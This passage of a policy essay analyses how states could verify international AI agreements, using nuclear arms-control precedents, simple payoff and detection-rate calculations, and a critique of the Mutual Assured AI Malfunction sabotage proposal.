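The political half of the loop has a good precedent in the debates over banning nuclear tests. Experts knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how easily depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating easy, and supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects the same kind of dispute over AI, where a critic could always describe one more way to split a training run among companies or countries.

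The technical half is less certain. Daley gives no case in which better analysis ended a deal, and monitoring has sometimes reduced the need for later access. Fifteen years of counting Russian mobile missiles gave the United States enough confidence to accept looser checks under New START. Better analysis of satellite images also requires no new access. The danger is greatest for data that the monitored country hands over and can't take back.

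Daley's remedy is "filterability", which extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from single tools to the whole monitoring system. He would have experts use agreed assumptions about the attacker to test how much repeated questions reveal, and base new demands for access on the results. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a major state, and that no agreement can govern what intelligence agencies infer from their other sources.

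### Why a confident leader would refuse

The equipment matters only if both countries want the deal. Daley thinks mutual warning is attractive when neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, and when a rushed response to a surprise would do more harm than secrecy would do good. A country that expects its lead to last has no reason to join, because warning would help its rival catch up or interfere.

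Suppose the deal is worth 3 to the leader, while secrecy is worth 6 if the lead lasts and 1 if it doesn't. The leader prefers the deal only if it thinks the chance of a lasting lead is below 40 percent. At 60 percent, secrecy is worth 4 and the leader refuses the deal, however little the equipment leaks. The leader might change its mind if monitoring showed that the rival was closer than it thought, but it would have to join the deal before it could get that information from it.

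### Visibility that supports sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose a harsher reason to join an agreement. They argue that a great power will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a monopoly on vastly superior AI. It would start with spying and covert interference and, if necessary, move on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

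The threat of sabotage would change the leader's calculation. If successful sabotage makes secrecy worthless, a leader who is 60 percent sure of a lasting lead prefers the deal once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 25 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat also gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help each side tell a dangerous project from a data center that answers customers' questions and avoid sabotaging the data center. They compare such inspections to Open Skies. They also suggest AI inspectors that report only a verdict, joint off-switches, and agreements not to fortify data centers, since a project that rivals can't sabotage would upset the balance.

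In most of the agreements described so far, a country's exposure to attack was an unwanted side effect of inspection, but this scheme depends on that exposure. Whether inspection makes attacks less likely depends on what each side would have done without inspection. Suppose a government loses 1 unit by attacking a harmless site and 4 units by leaving a dangerous one alone, so it attacks whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 20 percent. Inspection flags every dangerous site and one in ten harmless sites.

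| Dangerous sites among 100 | Attacks without inspection | Attacks with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100, of which 70 on harmless sites | 37, of which 7 on harmless sites |
| 10 | None | 19, of which 9 on harmless sites |

Inspection prevents most of the harm in the first row and enables all of the harm in the second. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the ten dangerous projects stopped in the second row as a success. The governments that own the other nine sites would disagree, and some would retaliate.

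Covert sabotage also creates false alarms. Training runs can fail without any interference, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this helps saboteurs escape notice. But the country in the lead could also blame its rival for a run that failed by chance, and might suspect that the treaty's sensors had shown the rival where to strike. Iran faced a similar problem when it was attacked days after inspectors had checked its uranium.

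### Ways of sharing control

Proposals for making the equipment acceptable to both sides mostly combine four ideas.

| Remedy | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint design | Seismic monitoring for the nuclear test ban | A sound design doesn't prove that the device matches it |
| Equipment from both sides | Open Skies, where the host could supply its own aircraft | Each added device is another possible spy |
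| Third-party hosts | Seismic stations in many countries | The host may need American permission to buy chips |
| Random selection of devices | Warhead-checking experiments | Weak protection against a single altered device |

Joint design of checking equipment has the best record. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, and did much of this work before governments were ready to negotiate. Fist says the United States and the Soviet Union also jointly developed the X-ray scanner that checked missiles leaving a Soviet factory under the 1987 treaty, though Coe and Vaynman credit American negotiators with the idea. The scanner measured only a missile's diameter, and its use shows that rivals will accept a device when both know exactly what it measures. AI moves too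 fast for 20 years of preparation, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. Baker and colleagues recommend that both countries use one simple, published design and watch each other manufacture it.

If each side installs its own device, a cheat has to deceive both. Suppose each device catches 80 percent of violations and wrongly accuses an honest party 5 percent of the time, independently of the other. If one alarm is enough to report a violation, the pair catches 96 percent of violations but wrongly accuses an honest party nearly 10 percent of the time. If both devices must raise an alarm, false accusations fall to 0.25 percent, but the pair catches only 64 percent of violations. A second device also gives the host more equipment to search for hidden transmitters, a problem Open Skies avoided by using a single aircraft.

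Neutral territory has worked for listening devices. Fist describes a network of about 300 stations, in as many as 100 countries, that detects nuclear tests. A data center is harder to place on neutral territory. The American rule of November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so a neutral center in Singapore would need Washington's consent to open. UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq, is also a warning because it depended on member states for its equipment.

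Under random selection, one side supplies more devices than needed, and the other chooses which to install and which to take apart. If 5 devices in 100 contain something hidden, taking apart 10 finds at least one of them 42 percent of the time, and taking apart 30 does so 84 percent of the time. If only one device is altered, taking apart 10 finds it 10 percent of the time. Random selection protects the checking side well, because a country hiding a large training run would probably have to alter many devices. It protects the host less, because a spy may need to alter only one. The warhead experiments used this kind of selection for the detectors. New START let inspectors choose which missile to open, but that is a precedent for random checks of weapons, not of the checking equipment.

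The two governments can share monitoring records more easily than control over a shutdown switch. Both can receive the same records at the same moment, but if a shutdown requires both to agree, the accused government will refuse. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If each government and a neutral third party held a key, and any two keys could trigger a shutdown, the third party would decide every dispute. Each government would then have to trust it with the power to turn off its most valuable computers. An agreement that only gives warning, like Daley's, doesn't need a shutdown switch.
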